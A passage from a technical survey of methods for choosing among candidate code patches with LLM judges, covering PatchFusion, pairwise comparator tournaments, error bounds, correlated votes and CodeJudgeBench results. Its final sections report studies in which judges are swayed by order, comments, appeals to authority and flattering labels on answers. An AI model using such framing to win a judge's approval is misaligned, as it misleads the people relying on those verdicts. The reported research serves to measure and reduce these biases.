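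The ByteDance team's test of DeiBase on SWE-bench Verified also covered Augment's judge and Trae Agent. Each method used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose among the same three patches per issue. "Filtered" means the team removed duplicates and ran the regression tests before giving the patches to Augment's judge.

| Author of the patches | Random choice | DeiBase | Augment's judge | Augment's judge, filtered | Trae Agent | Oracle |
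|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 61.3% | 62.3% | 63.1% | 64.3% | 66.4% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.4% | 53.5% | 55.4% | 59.3% | 62.3% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.4% | 53.1% | 54.9% | 56.6% | 59.0% | 63.0% |
| One patch from each | 56.3% | 55.9% | 58.9% | 61.1% | 65.7% | 73.4% |

Trae Agent recovered between 55% and 69% of the possible gain over random choice, and Augment's judge recovered between 15% and 30%. The high recovery on Gemini's patches is less useful than it looks, because a single attempt by Claude, the stronger model, resolved 61.3% of issues, almost as many as Trae Agent resolved by having Claude choose among three of Gemini's patches. Mixing patches from the three models raised the oracle rate to 73.4%, but Trae Agent did slightly better with three patches from Claude than with the mix.

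The comparison was also a little unfair to Augment, because its own system used o1 as the judge. If o1 had added a couple of points here too, the filtered version would have roughly matched Trae Agent on Claude's patches, but a clear gap would have remained on the mixed pool.

To see which parts mattered, the team removed them one at a time. On the mixed pool, where the full system scored 65.7%, the results were:

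- 63.4% without the regression tests
- 63.2% without removing duplicates
- 62.6% with one run of the selector agent instead of a vote
- 61.8% with neither regression tests nor the removal of duplicates
- 61.8% with Augment's judge in place of the selector agent

The improvement came from more than one part. Running the judge repeatedly added about three points, nearly as much as giving it tools. Trae Agent's best-known result, 75.2% on the leaderboard, can't be compared with these figures because, as Trae announced, it used Claude 4.

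### PatchFusion: agreement between parts of patches

PatchFusion, published in July 2026, uses agreement between patches instead of a judge or tests. Like Agentless, it counts agreement between identical patches, but it also counts agreement between similar ones.

PatchFusion first counts exact copies of each patch. It then groups patches that edit the same files and share many names, and picks the group with the strongest support. Within that group it chooses a representative patch, favouring one that has many copies and resembles the rest of the pool. Finally, it breaks the patches into edits, each a stretch of old code and its replacement, and rebuilds the representative from edits that appear in at least two candidates. If the result doesn't pass checks on its size and support, PatchFusion submits the representative unchanged.

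The last step can produce a correct patch when the pool has none. *A Single Patch Is Not Enough* gives an example from Django, where a command that opens a database shell lost the user's environment settings. The fix required changes in two places. All six candidates failed, so submitting any one of them whole could not have solved the issue. However, three had made one of the changes correctly and three had made the other. PatchFusion combined the two changes, and the result passed the hidden tests.

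The researchers tested PatchFusion on patches from six systems for SWE-bench Verified and seven for SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 issues in other programming languages. All the selectors worked from the same patches.

| Selector | Verified, of 500 | Multilingual, of 300 | Time per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 388.0 | 212.3 | – |
| Best single system | 396 | 218 | – |
| Vote among identical patches | 384 | 217 | 0.07 ms |
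| Same vote after regression tests | 392 | 222 | 386 s |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge | 396 | 214 | 1.26 s |
| Patch most similar to the others | 403 | 219 | 0.02 ms |
| PatchFusion | 426 | 236 | 3.28 ms |
| Oracle | 443 | 263 | – |

PatchFusion achieved 69% of the possible gain over random choice on Verified and 47% on Multilingual. Against the best single system, it achieved 64% and 40% of the possible gain. Most of the improvement came from selecting among patches, since PatchFusion still solved 421 issues on Verified and 230 on Multilingual without the step that recombines edits. Voting by counting identical patches did slightly worse than random choice on Verified, probably because different systems seldom write exactly the same code.

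Agreement between patches may be an unusually good sign of correctness on this benchmark, because leading models have memorized some of the official fixes, as OpenAI found. If several systems reproduce the same memorized fix, their patches will agree and be correct. On a new bug, agreement would have to come from solving the problem independently.

PatchFusion also depends on having varied patches. In a test on Java bugs from Defects4J, all the patches came from one model. With two patches per bug, PatchFusion found a passing patch for 67.7% of the bugs that had one. With ten patches, this fell to 57.8%.

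Most of PatchFusion's remaining errors on the two SWE-bench sets are of a kind common to any vote, where a more typical patch is chosen over a correct one. Before the recombining step, PatchFusion missed 55 issues for which the pool had a correct patch. In 42 of these, it found the right group of patches but chose the wrong member. In 38 of the 42, the correct patch was less like the rest of the pool than the one it chose.

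### How strong was the judge that PatchFusion beat?

*A Single Patch Is Not Enough* concludes that the final decision should "stay cheap and deterministic", because the model-based selectors it tested were slower and chose no better. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a capable model, but the setup made it a weak judge. The researchers called it once per issue, with about 4,000 tokens of input for the issue and all the patches, so it saw the patches in only one order and voted once. It could not access the repository or run anything.

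This is close to Augment's judge, and DeepSeek recovered 15% of the possible gain on Verified, the same share that Augment's judge recovered on Trae's mixed pool. Filtering, tools and repeated votes raised recovery on that pool to 55%. PatchFusion recovered 69%, but on different patches, so the two figures don't show which method is better. The experiment shows that agreement among strong systems is a better guide than one quick reading by a model, but it doesn't show how PatchFusion would compare with the selectors in CodeMonkeys or Trae Agent.

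The researchers also let DeepSeek write a final patch after seeing the candidates. This solved only 317 issues on Verified, 79 fewer than when it had to choose one of them. For 96 issues, its patch was too badly formed to apply to the code. For 92 issues, it wrote a new patch that failed, although the candidates included a correct one.

The test-based selector was also at a disadvantage because it used regression tests but no reproduction tests. In Agentless, reproduction tests had brought 15 of the 19 extra fixes. But the selector had the advantage of using the benchmark's own list of PASS_TO_PASS tests, which a developer with a new bug would not have. Xia and colleagues had avoided that list at the request of the benchmark's maintainers. With it, Agentless would have fixed 98 issues instead of 96.

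PatchFusion's speed is a bigger advantage over running tests than over using a judge. Running the regression tests on every candidate took more than six minutes per issue. A judge that answers in just over a second adds little to the time an agent needs to write several patches, and even the much more elaborate selection in CodeMonkeys accounted for under 6% of the total cost. For most users, a slower selector would be worth using if it found more correct patches.

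A judge could also choose among the patches in the group PatchFusion selects. In 42 cases, PatchFusion found the right group but chose the wrong patch from it. Choosing among these few similar patches is a much smaller task than reading the whole pool, and it suits a judge that can write a test that distinguishes two patches. The researchers suggest combining PatchFusion with a model-based agent in future work.

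## Critics and pairwise contests with GPT-5.4 nano: how much a weak judge recovers

The judge that lost to PatchFusion had to choose among all the patches in a single call. In May 2026, Sunkaraneni and colleagues instead split the choice into dozens of short decisions, each about one patch or a pair. They used GPT-5.4 nano, one of OpenAI's small, cheap models, both to write the patches and, in a fresh context, to judge them. The judge saw only the issue and the patches, and it couldn't run code.

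For each issue in SWE-bench Verified, the researchers ran a simple coding agent eight times and saved the patches. Every version of the selector chose from the same patches, so differences in their results come from the selection alone.

### Yes-or-no critics

A critic is a pointwise judge that reads the issue and one patch and decides whether the patch resolves it. It is prompted to trace the bug to the code responsible, check that the patch changes that code, and work out what the patched code does with the smallest input that triggers the bug.

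This can catch a patch to the wrong function, but it can also miss a partial fix. For the tag function, the smallest such input is probably something like `"a, b"`. Patch B, which deletes one space after each comma, handles that input correctly, so a critic that follows the instructions may well approve it.

Nano judged each patch five times. In the version that scored highest, the selector removed only the patches that got no yes votes.

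### The comparator prompt

A judge, called the comparator, then compares the surviving patches in pairs, using the prompt described earlier. It must form the smallest hypothesis about what is wrong, based on the issue text alone, and check both patches against it. If only one patch fits the hypothesis, that patch wins. If both fit, the comparator should prefer the one that changes less behaviour elsewhere. If neither fits, or both do the same thing, it should answer TIE.

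The prompt also tells the judge to ignore "aesthetics, ambition, and visible effort", so a patch shouldn't win because it makes more changes or looks more thorough. For example, the judge should prefer a 4-kilobyte patch that fixes the bug to an 11-kilobyte patch that leaves it in place.

These rules guard against a preference for long patches, but they make the verdict depend heavily on the judge's hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is that `split_tags` "keeps the space after a comma". Both tag patches fix that, but Patch A also removes tabs and line breaks, so the rule about other behaviour would favour Patch B, the wrong one. If the hypothesis is that the function "keeps spaces around tags", as the user reported, only Patch A fixes the bug. Sunkaraneni and colleagues don't report how the comparator performs without these instructions.

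The judge compares each pair of patches in both orders, and a patch wins only if the judge picks it both times. If the two verdicts differ, the pair counts as a tie, so a patch can't win just because of its position in the prompt.

### Choosing a winner from the contests

Under the main rule, Copeland's, the judge compares every pair of patches, which takes 28 contests for eight patches. A patch earns one point for each win and nothing for a tie. The patch with the most points is submitted, and if several share the lead, the selector takes the one the agent produced first.

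A single-elimination bracket of eight patches needs only seven contests, but one wrong verdict can eliminate a correct patch. If only one patch is correct and the judge prefers it to a wrong patch 59% of the time, it wins all three rounds about 21% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random pick. Under Copeland's rule, the correct patch can lose a contest and still finish first.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues compared several rules with five votes per pair. In one of these, "sequential king", the current leader faces one challenger after another, as the name suggests.

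| Rule | Resolved | Issues, of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | 75.8% | 379 |
| Sequential | 75.6% | 378 |
| Single elimination | 74.6% | 373 |
| Copeland, without patches that got no yes votes | 76.4% | 382 |
| Copeland, with only patches that got five yes votes | 76.0% | 380 |

Adding critics raised Copeland's total by three issues, too few to show that they help. In the paper's cost analysis, the same number of comparator votes gave 76.19% without critics and 76.13% with them, so most of the improvement over a single attempt comes from the pairwise contests.

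### What nano recovered, and at what cost

A single attempt resolved 67.0% of issues, the best selector 76.4%, and the oracle 79.0%, so the selector recovered 78.3% of the possible gain. But the 67.0% comes from a separate run. The eight saved patches averaged 68.4%, and recovery from that baseline is about 75%. Both recovery rates are higher than any in the Trae Agent or PatchFusion experiments, though those used different patches.

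The researchers also tried the comparator, with three votes per pair and no critics, on patches from three other models. The table shows the share of issues resolved, with random choice as the baseline for recovery.

| Author of the patches | Random choice | Shortest patch | Comparator | Oracle | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.4% | 69.4% | 75.7% | 79.0% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.4% | 65.4% | 72.3% | 79.2% | 46% |
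| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 53.8% | 29.4% | 67.1% | 76.6% | 58% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 56.0% | 62.8% | 61.0% | 74.8% | 27% |

The 78.3% is the method's best result, and it more often recovered about half of the possible gain. On Gemma's patches, the comparator did worse than a rule of always taking the shortest patch. But that rule did very badly on the patches from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so it isn't a safe replacement.

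Judging with one or three votes per pair cost much less than writing the patches. The eight attempts cost about 90 cents per issue. One comparator vote per pair added 7 cents and raised the resolve rate from 68.4% to 75.48%. Three votes per pair cost 20 cents, for a total of $1.10, and reached 76.16%. Fifteen votes cost 96 cents and reached only 75.89%. The one-vote setting used about 26 calls per issue, fewer than the 28 possible pairs, so it apparently showed each pair in only one order.

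The reported costs suggest that eight attempts by a weak model plus a good selector cost roughly as much as one attempt by a strong model. Sunkaraneni and colleagues cite a result for Claude Opus 4.5 of 76.4% at $1.05 per issue, with no selection. The two costs come from different setups, so the comparison is approximate.

### The comparator edge

The theory behind the system starts from how often the judge prefers a correct patch to a wrong one. The comparator edge is the amount by which that chance exceeds one half. To measure it, the researchers count a tie as half a correct answer:

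**edge = (1 − tie rate) × (accuracy when the judge picks a side − ½)**

For example, Qwen3.6-27B, judging patches without seeing the repository, answered TIE on 32% of pairs that contained one correct and one wrong patch. When it chose a patch, it was right 56% of the time. Its edge over a coin toss was therefore only 0.68 × 0.06, or about 0.04.

Judges had much larger edges in mathematics. On two sets of maths problems, a small Qwen model had edges of 0.40 and 0.38, and selection recovered 85% and 77% of the possible gain. On LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, the edge was 0.18 and selection recovered 46%. The paper doesn't report an edge for GPT-5.4 nano on patches.

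### The error bound

Repeating a comparison can turn a small edge into a reliable choice, under certain assumptions. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that the chance of ending up with a wrong patch is at most

**(1 − α)^k + k² e^(−βm − 2rσ²)**

The term (1 − α)^k is the chance that k independent attempts all fail, as in the formula for the oracle rate. Here α is a lower limit on one attempt's chance of solving the issue in question. Using nano's average of 68.4% for α gives a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that all eight patches fail, yet all eight failed on 21% of issues. The average is misleading here because some issues are easy for nano and others are nearly impossible.

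The rest of the formula covers the case in which the pool has a correct patch but the selector picks a wrong one. It has three parts:

- **e^(−βm)** limits the chance that a wrong patch gets past the critics. Each wrong patch faces m critic calls, and each call rejects it with probability at least β. The chance of surviving all of them is at most (1 − β)^m, which is never more than e^(−βm).
- **e^(−2rσ²)** limits the chance that a correct patch fails to beat a given wrong one. Here r is the number of votes per pair and σ is the edge. The expression comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent votes is likely to fall below its expected value.
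- **k²** is a generous count of the pairs in which this could go wrong.

If every correct patch beats every wrong one, Copeland's rule must choose a correct patch. With five wrong patches in the pool, each correct patch earns at least five points. A wrong patch can beat only the other four wrong ones, so it earns four at most.

The basic bound assumes that a single rejection removes a patch and that critics never reject a correct one, but real critics sometimes do. Qwen3.6-27B, used as a critic, accepted 94% of correct patches and rejected only 4% of wrong ones. If its errors were independent across calls, five calls under the one-rejection rule would keep about 73% of the correct patches and 82% of the wrong ones, so correct patches would make up a smaller share of the pool. A second version of the bound adds a term for false rejections, which grows with each additional call.

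### Why the formula asks for 440 votes

Take eight patches, no critics and an edge of 0.09, which is what Qwen3.6-27B achieved when it could see the repository. The limit on choosing a wrong patch becomes

**64 × e^(−2r × 0.09²) = 64 × e^(−0.0162r)**

At an edge of 0.09, the bound falls below 5% only when r reaches about 440 votes per pair, which is more than 12,000 calls per issue for 28 pairs. At an edge of 0.04, it takes about 2,200 votes per pair, because halving the edge quadruples the votes required. With three votes per pair and an edge of 0.09, the bound is about 61. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound provides no information about the number of votes that worked well in practice.

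The bound is loose for several reasons. With eight patches, the factor k² is 64, but at most 16 pairs contain one correct and one wrong patch, and only seven do if a single patch is correct. Hoeffding's inequality also allows for a worse spread of votes than a judge with this edge would produce. With one correct patch and a more exact calculation for each pair, about 180 votes would be enough. Even that is more than necessary, because the proof treats any lost contest as a failure, although a correct patch can lose one and still finish first.

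The calculation is too optimistic in another respect. The proof requires an edge of at least σ on every pair of a correct and a wrong patch, but the measured 0.09 is an average over many pairs. A judge that always picked the correct patch on 59% of pairs and always picked the wrong one on the other 41% would also have an average edge of 0.09, but 440 of its votes would give the same verdicts as one.

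### Votes that share their mistakes

Real judges are somewhere between that example and the independent votes in the proof. As with DeiBase's repeated scores, extra votes can correct a one-off mistake but not a misreading of the issue, which is likely to recur because every call uses the same model and text. Over many issues, the votes on a pair are therefore correlated, so when one is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too.

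The results with different numbers of votes are consistent with this. Three votes per pair worked slightly better than one, but fifteen worked no better than three. If nano were better than chance on every pair, the extra votes should have kept reducing mistakes.

Using several judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because they can make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine judges that labelled text, a different task from judging code. By a standard formula, the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited panel would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

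Repeated judging does harm when the judge consistently prefers the wrong answer. Sunkaraneni and colleagues found this in CommonGen, a task in which a model must use a given list of words. The model's first answer succeeded 80.5% of the time, but the answers that comparators selected succeeded only about 73% of the time.

### Asking different questions instead of repeating one

If repeated votes share the same mistakes, asking about different aspects of the answers might help more than repeating the same question. Guan and Du (2026) tested this in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and chess, but not on code.

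Each contest in their system has five judges, all instances of one model with different instructions. In mathematics, for instance, one looks for mistakes, another compares how the solutions handle edge cases, and another checks the units. Each judge sees both solutions in both orders and can answer "no preference". The solution with more votes advances in a single-elimination bracket.

Guan and Du tested whether the different questions mattered by replacing them with the single question of which solution is better, asked either once or five times. The table shows how accurately the smaller GPT-5-mini judged solutions by GPT-5.2.

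| Task | One general vote | Five general votes | Five aspect votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, competition maths | 66.7% | 69.3% | 82.7% |
| HMMT, harder competition maths | 28.0% | 31.2% | 39.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 10.3% | 11.0% | 15.0% |
| Legal chess moves | 59.3% | 61.7% | 70.0% |

Asking the same question four more times added at most about three points, while asking five different questions added four to thirteen points more. Guan and Du attribute this to shared mistakes, but their general question was also vague. A prompt like nano's, which asks specifically about correctness, might have closed part of the gap without asking about separate aspects.

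Judging patches this way would require choosing the aspects carefully. One of the five maths judges compares solutions on which is "more comprehensive and well-explained", a criterion close to the visible effort that nano's prompt excludes.

Guan and Du's chess results support Copeland's rule fairly strongly, although they defend the single-elimination bracket as capturing most of the available information. On legal chess moves, a single attempt by GPT-5.2 scored 57.3%, the bracket 70.0%, Copeland 75.7% and the oracle 80%. The bracket recovered 56% of the possible gain and Copeland 81%, but Copeland needed four times as many contests. With nano's patches, the two rules differed by only about one point.

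### Replacing ties with finer scores

A judge can also lose information by scoring in whole numbers. On grade-school maths problems, Sunkaraneni and colleagues found that critics gave several of the eight answers the same top score 93% of the time. Critics alone reached 62.8% on these problems, compared with 75.5% for pairwise comparison.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier*, from July 2026, reduces ties by using the probabilities behind each score. The judge reads two complete agent runs and rates each on a 20-point scale. Before it prints a score, it assigns a probability to every possible score. If it gives 15 a probability of 60% and 16 a probability of 40%, it would usually print 15, but the system records the weighted average, 15.4. Two runs that would both have received a 15 therefore seldom tie.

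In one example, the judge made 100 comparisons between a correct and a wrong attempt to speed up a database query. With printed scores from 1 to 5, it preferred the correct run 12 times, never preferred the wrong one, and tied 88 times. With averaged scores on the same scale, it was right 69 times and wrong 31 times. The 20-point scale improved this to 77 and 23. Counting ties as half, the judge's edge over chance rose from 0.06 to 0.19 and then 0.27. The finer scores are worth the added wrong verdicts when the system has to submit something, but a tie would be more useful to someone deciding whether to trust either run.

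The system also averages over eight repetitions and three criteria: whether the run meets the requirements, whether its output has the right form, and whether its logs show errors. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it identified the better run 75% to 76% of the time with a single criterion and 78% of the time with all three. Sixteen repetitions raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%, but the gains shrank as repetitions increased, which the researchers attribute to correlated biases on hard examples.

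On SWE-bench Verified, the system recovered only about 25% of the possible gain over the average of its three patches per issue, much less than nano did. Its judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose a wrong patch on 31 issues where the pool had a correct one, compared with 13 for nano's best selector. The judge had to compare patches from three different models, all newer than itself, but the experiment doesn't test whether this caused the weaker result.

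The tournament design can't have made much difference either, since three patches form only three pairs. It matters more in large pools. With 20 runs per Terminal-Bench task, the system first compares each run with two others, then compares every run with a few leaders. With nine leaders, it reached 67.1% with 27% fewer comparisons than the full set of pairs, which gave 67.4%.

An earlier system, *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026), allows a direct comparison of pairwise and pointwise judging on patches. Its judge rates two solutions in one prompt, and wins by a large margin count for more. The system then pairs solutions with similar records, as in a Swiss chess tournament. *V1* reports that this beats pointwise scoring on programming and maths problems. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* reports that on SWE-bench Lite, single attempts averaged 23.5%, while pointwise scoring reached 29.7%, *V1* 31.0%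 and its own newer system 33.0%. *V1*'s lead of 1.3 points over pointwise scoring amounts to four issues, and it used three times as many judge calls. Pairwise judging may therefore have only a small advantage over a reasonably fine pointwise score on real patches.

### Giving the judge the repository

Finer scores make better use of the information a judge already has, but a judge that lacks the relevant facts needs more information. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that sampling more patches can't supply it. Suppose there are nine possible patches, eight of them correct, and nothing in the judge's input indicates which one is wrong. However many patches the agent produces, there will be at least one pair of a correct and a wrong patch on which the judge does no better than chance.

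One experiment tested how the information given to a judge affects its choices. Qwen3.6-27B wrote a fixed pool of eight patches per issue and also judged them. In one condition, the judge saw only the issue and the patches. In the other, it also had access to the repository, so it could, for example, look up a function that a patch calls.

| | Issue and patches only | With the repository |
|---|---|---|
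| Ties | 32% | 33% |
| Accuracy when the judge picks a side | 56% | 63% |
| Comparator edge | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Issues resolved | 67.0% | 69.6% |
| Recovery, as reported | 24% | 40% |

The judge's decisions were correct more often, though it didn't make them more often. The patches stayed the same, so the 13 extra issues solved came from better selection, but judging was slower.

The reported recovery rates of 24% and 40% are probably both too high. They imply that a single attempt resolved about 63% of issues, but the paper elsewhere gives the average for this pool as 66.4%. Measured from 66.4%, recovery was about 5% without the repository and about 25% with it. The improvement is still clear, but the judge without the repository did hardly better than chance.

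The choice of judge may matter at least as much as access to the repository. In the comparison of four pools, the comparator reached 72.3% on patches from the same model, apparently with a different judge model and no access to the repository.

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) gives further evidence that better information helps, in this case with pointwise judging. An agent writes a rubric for the issue, and a judge scores each of 16 patches against it. On SWE-bench Verified, the selected patches resolved 40.6% of issues for one model and 54.2% for another, compared with 37.1% and 50.2% for a classifier that scored the patches directly. Agent-written tests did worse than the classifier, at 33.6% and 49.0%, so having an agent gather evidence wasn't enough in itself.

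### When every patch is wrong

Nano's best selector failed on 118 of the 500 issues. On 105 of these (89%), none of the eight patches was correct, so a perfect judge would have chosen a correct patch on only the other 13. Doubling the number of attempts to 16 raised the oracle rate, the share of issues with at least one correct patch, only from 79.0% to 79.2%, or one more issue.

The system nevertheless submitted a patch for each of the 105 issues, because neither the comparator nor the critics can reject every patch. The comparator can answer TIE when neither patch fits its hypothesis, but if every contest ends in a tie, all eight patches have zero points and the selector submits the first one. If nano, acting as the critic, answered no five times for each of the eight patches, the filter would remove them all and the selector would fall back to the patch with the most yes votes. Since no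 patch would have any, the selector would again submit the first one.

The judge's uncertainty therefore goes unreported, although a developer might want to know that a patch had won with 40 votes against the whole pool. It isn't clear how reliable such a warning would be. A critic like Qwen3.6-27B, which accepted 96% of wrong patches, would rarely give one.

Guan and Du's system has the same limitation. When no judge has a preference, it picks one of the two solutions at random. For 57% of the problems in the harder maths competition, none of GPT-5.2's 16 attempts was correct, but the tournament still selected a winner each time.

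*Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Google that can decline to submit a patch. Before the agent starts, a model reads the bug report and estimates how likely the agent is to succeed, and the system skips the bug if the estimate is too low. After the agent writes a patch, the system runs builds and tests, and a model describes what a correct fix should do. A second model call then judges each patch separately against that description, without comparing patches.

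On 174 bugs reported by Google employees, 11% of the agent's patches passed a test the system had not seen. Skipping unpromising bugs raised the success rate among the remaining patches to 21%, and rejecting unpromising patches raised it to 29%. The strictest combination of the two raised it to 53%, but left developers with patches for fewer bugs.

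## CodeJudgeBench: verdicts that change with order, comments and authorship

The prompt for GPT-5.4 nano includes an instruction to ignore visible effort, and the selector shows each pair of patches in both orders. These precautions guard against the judge being swayed by something other than the correctness of the code. Measuring how strongly judges are swayed requires pairs in which the better answer is already known. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 5,352 such pairs for *CodeJudgeBench* and tested 26 judges on them.

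### Pairs with a known answer

The problems come from programming contests, not repositories. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote several answers to each problem. The researchers ran the contest tests on these answers and paired one that passed with one that failed.

In 2,103 of the pairs, the judge compares two complete programs, and in 840 it compares two test cases. In the other 2,409, which are the closest to choosing a patch, the judge sees the problem, a faulty program, its error message and two attempted repairs.

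The judges can't run code. The prompt tells most of them to write their own solution before comparing the two answers, and it doesn't allow ties. Each pair appears twice, once with the correct answer first and once with it second, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows results for five of the judges.

| Judge | All three tasks | Repairs | Easy repairs | Hard repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.1% | 84.9% | 99.3% | 67.8% |
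| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.9% | 83.3% | 99.1% | 64.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.6% | 70.9% | 94.3% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6% | 71.5% | 94.4% | 46.9% |
| Self-Taught-70B | 56.4% | 59.9% | 76.4% | 45.6% |

Models that reason at length before answering did best. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, beat the much larger Self-Taught-70B, which Meta had trained as a judge. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are a poor guide to current judges. The kinds of mistakes the judges made are more likely than the scores to hold for newer models.

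Judges scored low on hard pairs partly because of how Jiang, Chen and colleagues defined difficulty. They sorted the pairs by how many of the strongest judges got them right, so a pair counts as hard because good judges failed on it. This is also how several judges could score below chance on these pairs.

### What changes when the answers swap places

Swapping the order of the two answers changed a judge's accuracy by up to 14%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to choose the second answer in all three tasks. Qwen3-32B judged complete programs more accurately when the correct one came first, and repairs more accurately when the correct one came second. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy changed the least.

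The difference in accuracy between the two orders understates how many verdicts depend on order, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs, and moving the correct answer to second place makes it wrong on 20 pairs it had got right and right on 15 it had got wrong. Its accuracy falls by only 5 points, although 35 verdicts changed. In *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) examined individual verdicts on code translation, generation and summaries. Even the large models that compared answers most accurately often gave inconsistent results when the order of the answers was swapped.

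### Ties and lost comparisons

Jiang, Chen and colleagues also had ten of the judges score programs separately, from 1 to 5. About half of the pairs ended in a tie. QwQ-32B, for example, gave the correct program the higher score in 46% of pairs and the wrong one in 7%, and tied the other 47%. Breaking the ties at random would have given it an accuracy of about 69%, compared with 77% when it saw the two programs together.

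The researchers conclude that pairwise judging suits code better than pointwise judging. Much of the difference may come from the five-point scale used in pointwise judging, which gives a judge little room to separate two programs it rates as probably correct.

Another test is closer to selecting from a pool. For each problem, the researchers took five answers and had the judge compare every correct answer with each wrong one. The judge succeeds only if it prefers the correct answer every time. If a judge is right in 82% of comparisons and its errors are independent, it will prefer a correct answer to all four wrong ones only about 45% of the time.

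Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 82% of these trials when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written the answers, but on only 42% when it had written them itself. All 17 judges in this test did worse on Gemini's answers, so self-preference doesn't explain the drop. A stronger model produces a mix of correct and wrong answers mainly on harder problems, and its mistakes are probably subtler. Judging patches may therefore get harder as the agents that write them improve.

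AceReason-Nemotron-14B and Qwen3-14B were almost equally accurate on single pairs of programs, at about 73% and 72%. In the test with Gemini's five answers, AceReason succeeded on 30% of trials and Qwen3 on 37%. The researchers attribute the gap to AceReason's stronger position bias.

A real selector has an easier task than this. Under Copeland's rule, a correct patch can lose one comparison and still win overall, and the selector succeeds if any correct patch wins.

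### Do comments carry evidence?

A code comment can give a judge useful information or only make the patch sound better. Suppose Patch B for the tag function had the comment `# a comma is followed by one space`. The judge could check that assumption against the bug report and see that it is wrong. A comment such as `# robust whitespace handling` makes no specific claim that the judge could check.

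Jiang, Chen and colleagues tested the effect of removing explanations and comments from the answers. They showed twelve judges the same answers as complete replies, as code with comments, and as code alone. Claude's replies usually contained only code, so it has no separate score for complete replies.

| What the judge saw | Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers | Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers | Average |
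|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete reply | 65.4% | 69.4% | – | 71.4% |
| Code with comments | 62.1% | 69.3% | 79.5% | 70.3% |
| Code alone | 60.8% | 67.8% | 79.2% | 69.3% |

Removing comments lowered the judges' scores by only about one point on average, though the paper calls the effect significant. Two of the twelve judges, QwQ-32B and Claude 4 Sonnet, did slightly better without comments. The researchers recommend showing the judge the complete reply, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judge, scored lowest in that format, at 80.6%, compared with 82.0% for code with comments.

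Removing comments lowered the judge's accuracy by an average of one point, which suggests that comments carry some evidence of correctness. If they only reassured the judge, and wrong programs had as many reassuring comments as correct ones, removing them shouldn't have lowered accuracy. The judge could be picking up on vagueness rather than information about the logic, since a model that has lost track of a problem may write vaguer comments. The small average drop could also hide larger effects, with comments exposing some mistakes and covering up others.

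### When the code looks better than it is

These comments were by-products of solving a problem, not attempts to persuade a judge. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tests changes that carry no evidence about whether code is correct. The researchers altered the appearance of programs in five languages but not their behavior, then asked models whether each program was correct. The changes swayed every judge tested, and larger models weren't reliably more resistant. In one example, a judge rejected a wrong program, then accepted it after the researchers added an appeal to authority. Attempts to reduce the problem didn't eliminate it.

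A judge can also reject correct code after a rewrite that doesn't change what the code does. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) took 332 correct functions that both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo had accepted and rewrote each one without changing its behavior, for example by renaming a variable or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. GPT-4-turbo then rejected 21% of the Java functions and 36% of the Python ones. Some of these reversals may be random, since the researchers chose functions that the model had accepted once and don't report having it judge the originals again. When they planted a bug instead, both models rejected at least 88% of the functions, so the verdicts did depend on the code.

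Code can mislead a judge without anyone tampering with it. *DevBench* (2026) compares human scores with those from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged one piece of code at a time without running it. The scores differed by more than two points on 50 of 450 samples, and in 31 of these the model was too generous. In 19 of the 31, the code looked plausible but had a small logical error, such as a loop that stopped one step early or late. In the other 12, the code did more than the task required. The model rewarded the extra functions and checks, while people marked them down. A judge could favor a patch with unrequested additions in the same way, a risk that nano's prompt is meant to reduce.

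### Changing the label and leaving the code alone

Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, separated presentation from code more strictly. They kept the answers in each CodeJudgeBench pair the same and changed only the judge's instructions, adding one short note at a time that labelled the two answers. One note called the first answer "a refined revision edited for clarity and correctness" and the second an unrefined draft. They tested eleven such notes and, as a twelfth factor, the order of the answers.

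The table shows accuracy on code repair for two small open models. In each row, the description applies to the first answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

| Note about the first answer | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, correct answer first | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, correct answer second | Qwen3-4B, correct answer first | Qwen3-4B, correct answer second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No note | 67.4% | 49.3% | 74.4% | 79.8% |
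| Confident, constructive tone | 93.0% | 12.7% | 83.6% | 73.8% |
| Refined revision | 87.7% | 20.0% | 84.0% | 67.5% |
| Follows an expert handbook | 82.8% | 26.5% | 79.2% | 73.4% |
| Gives step-by-step reasoning | 79.0% | 32.6% | 82.9% | 71.4% |
| Written by a well-known model | 72.5% | 42.5% | 77.8% | 78.7% |
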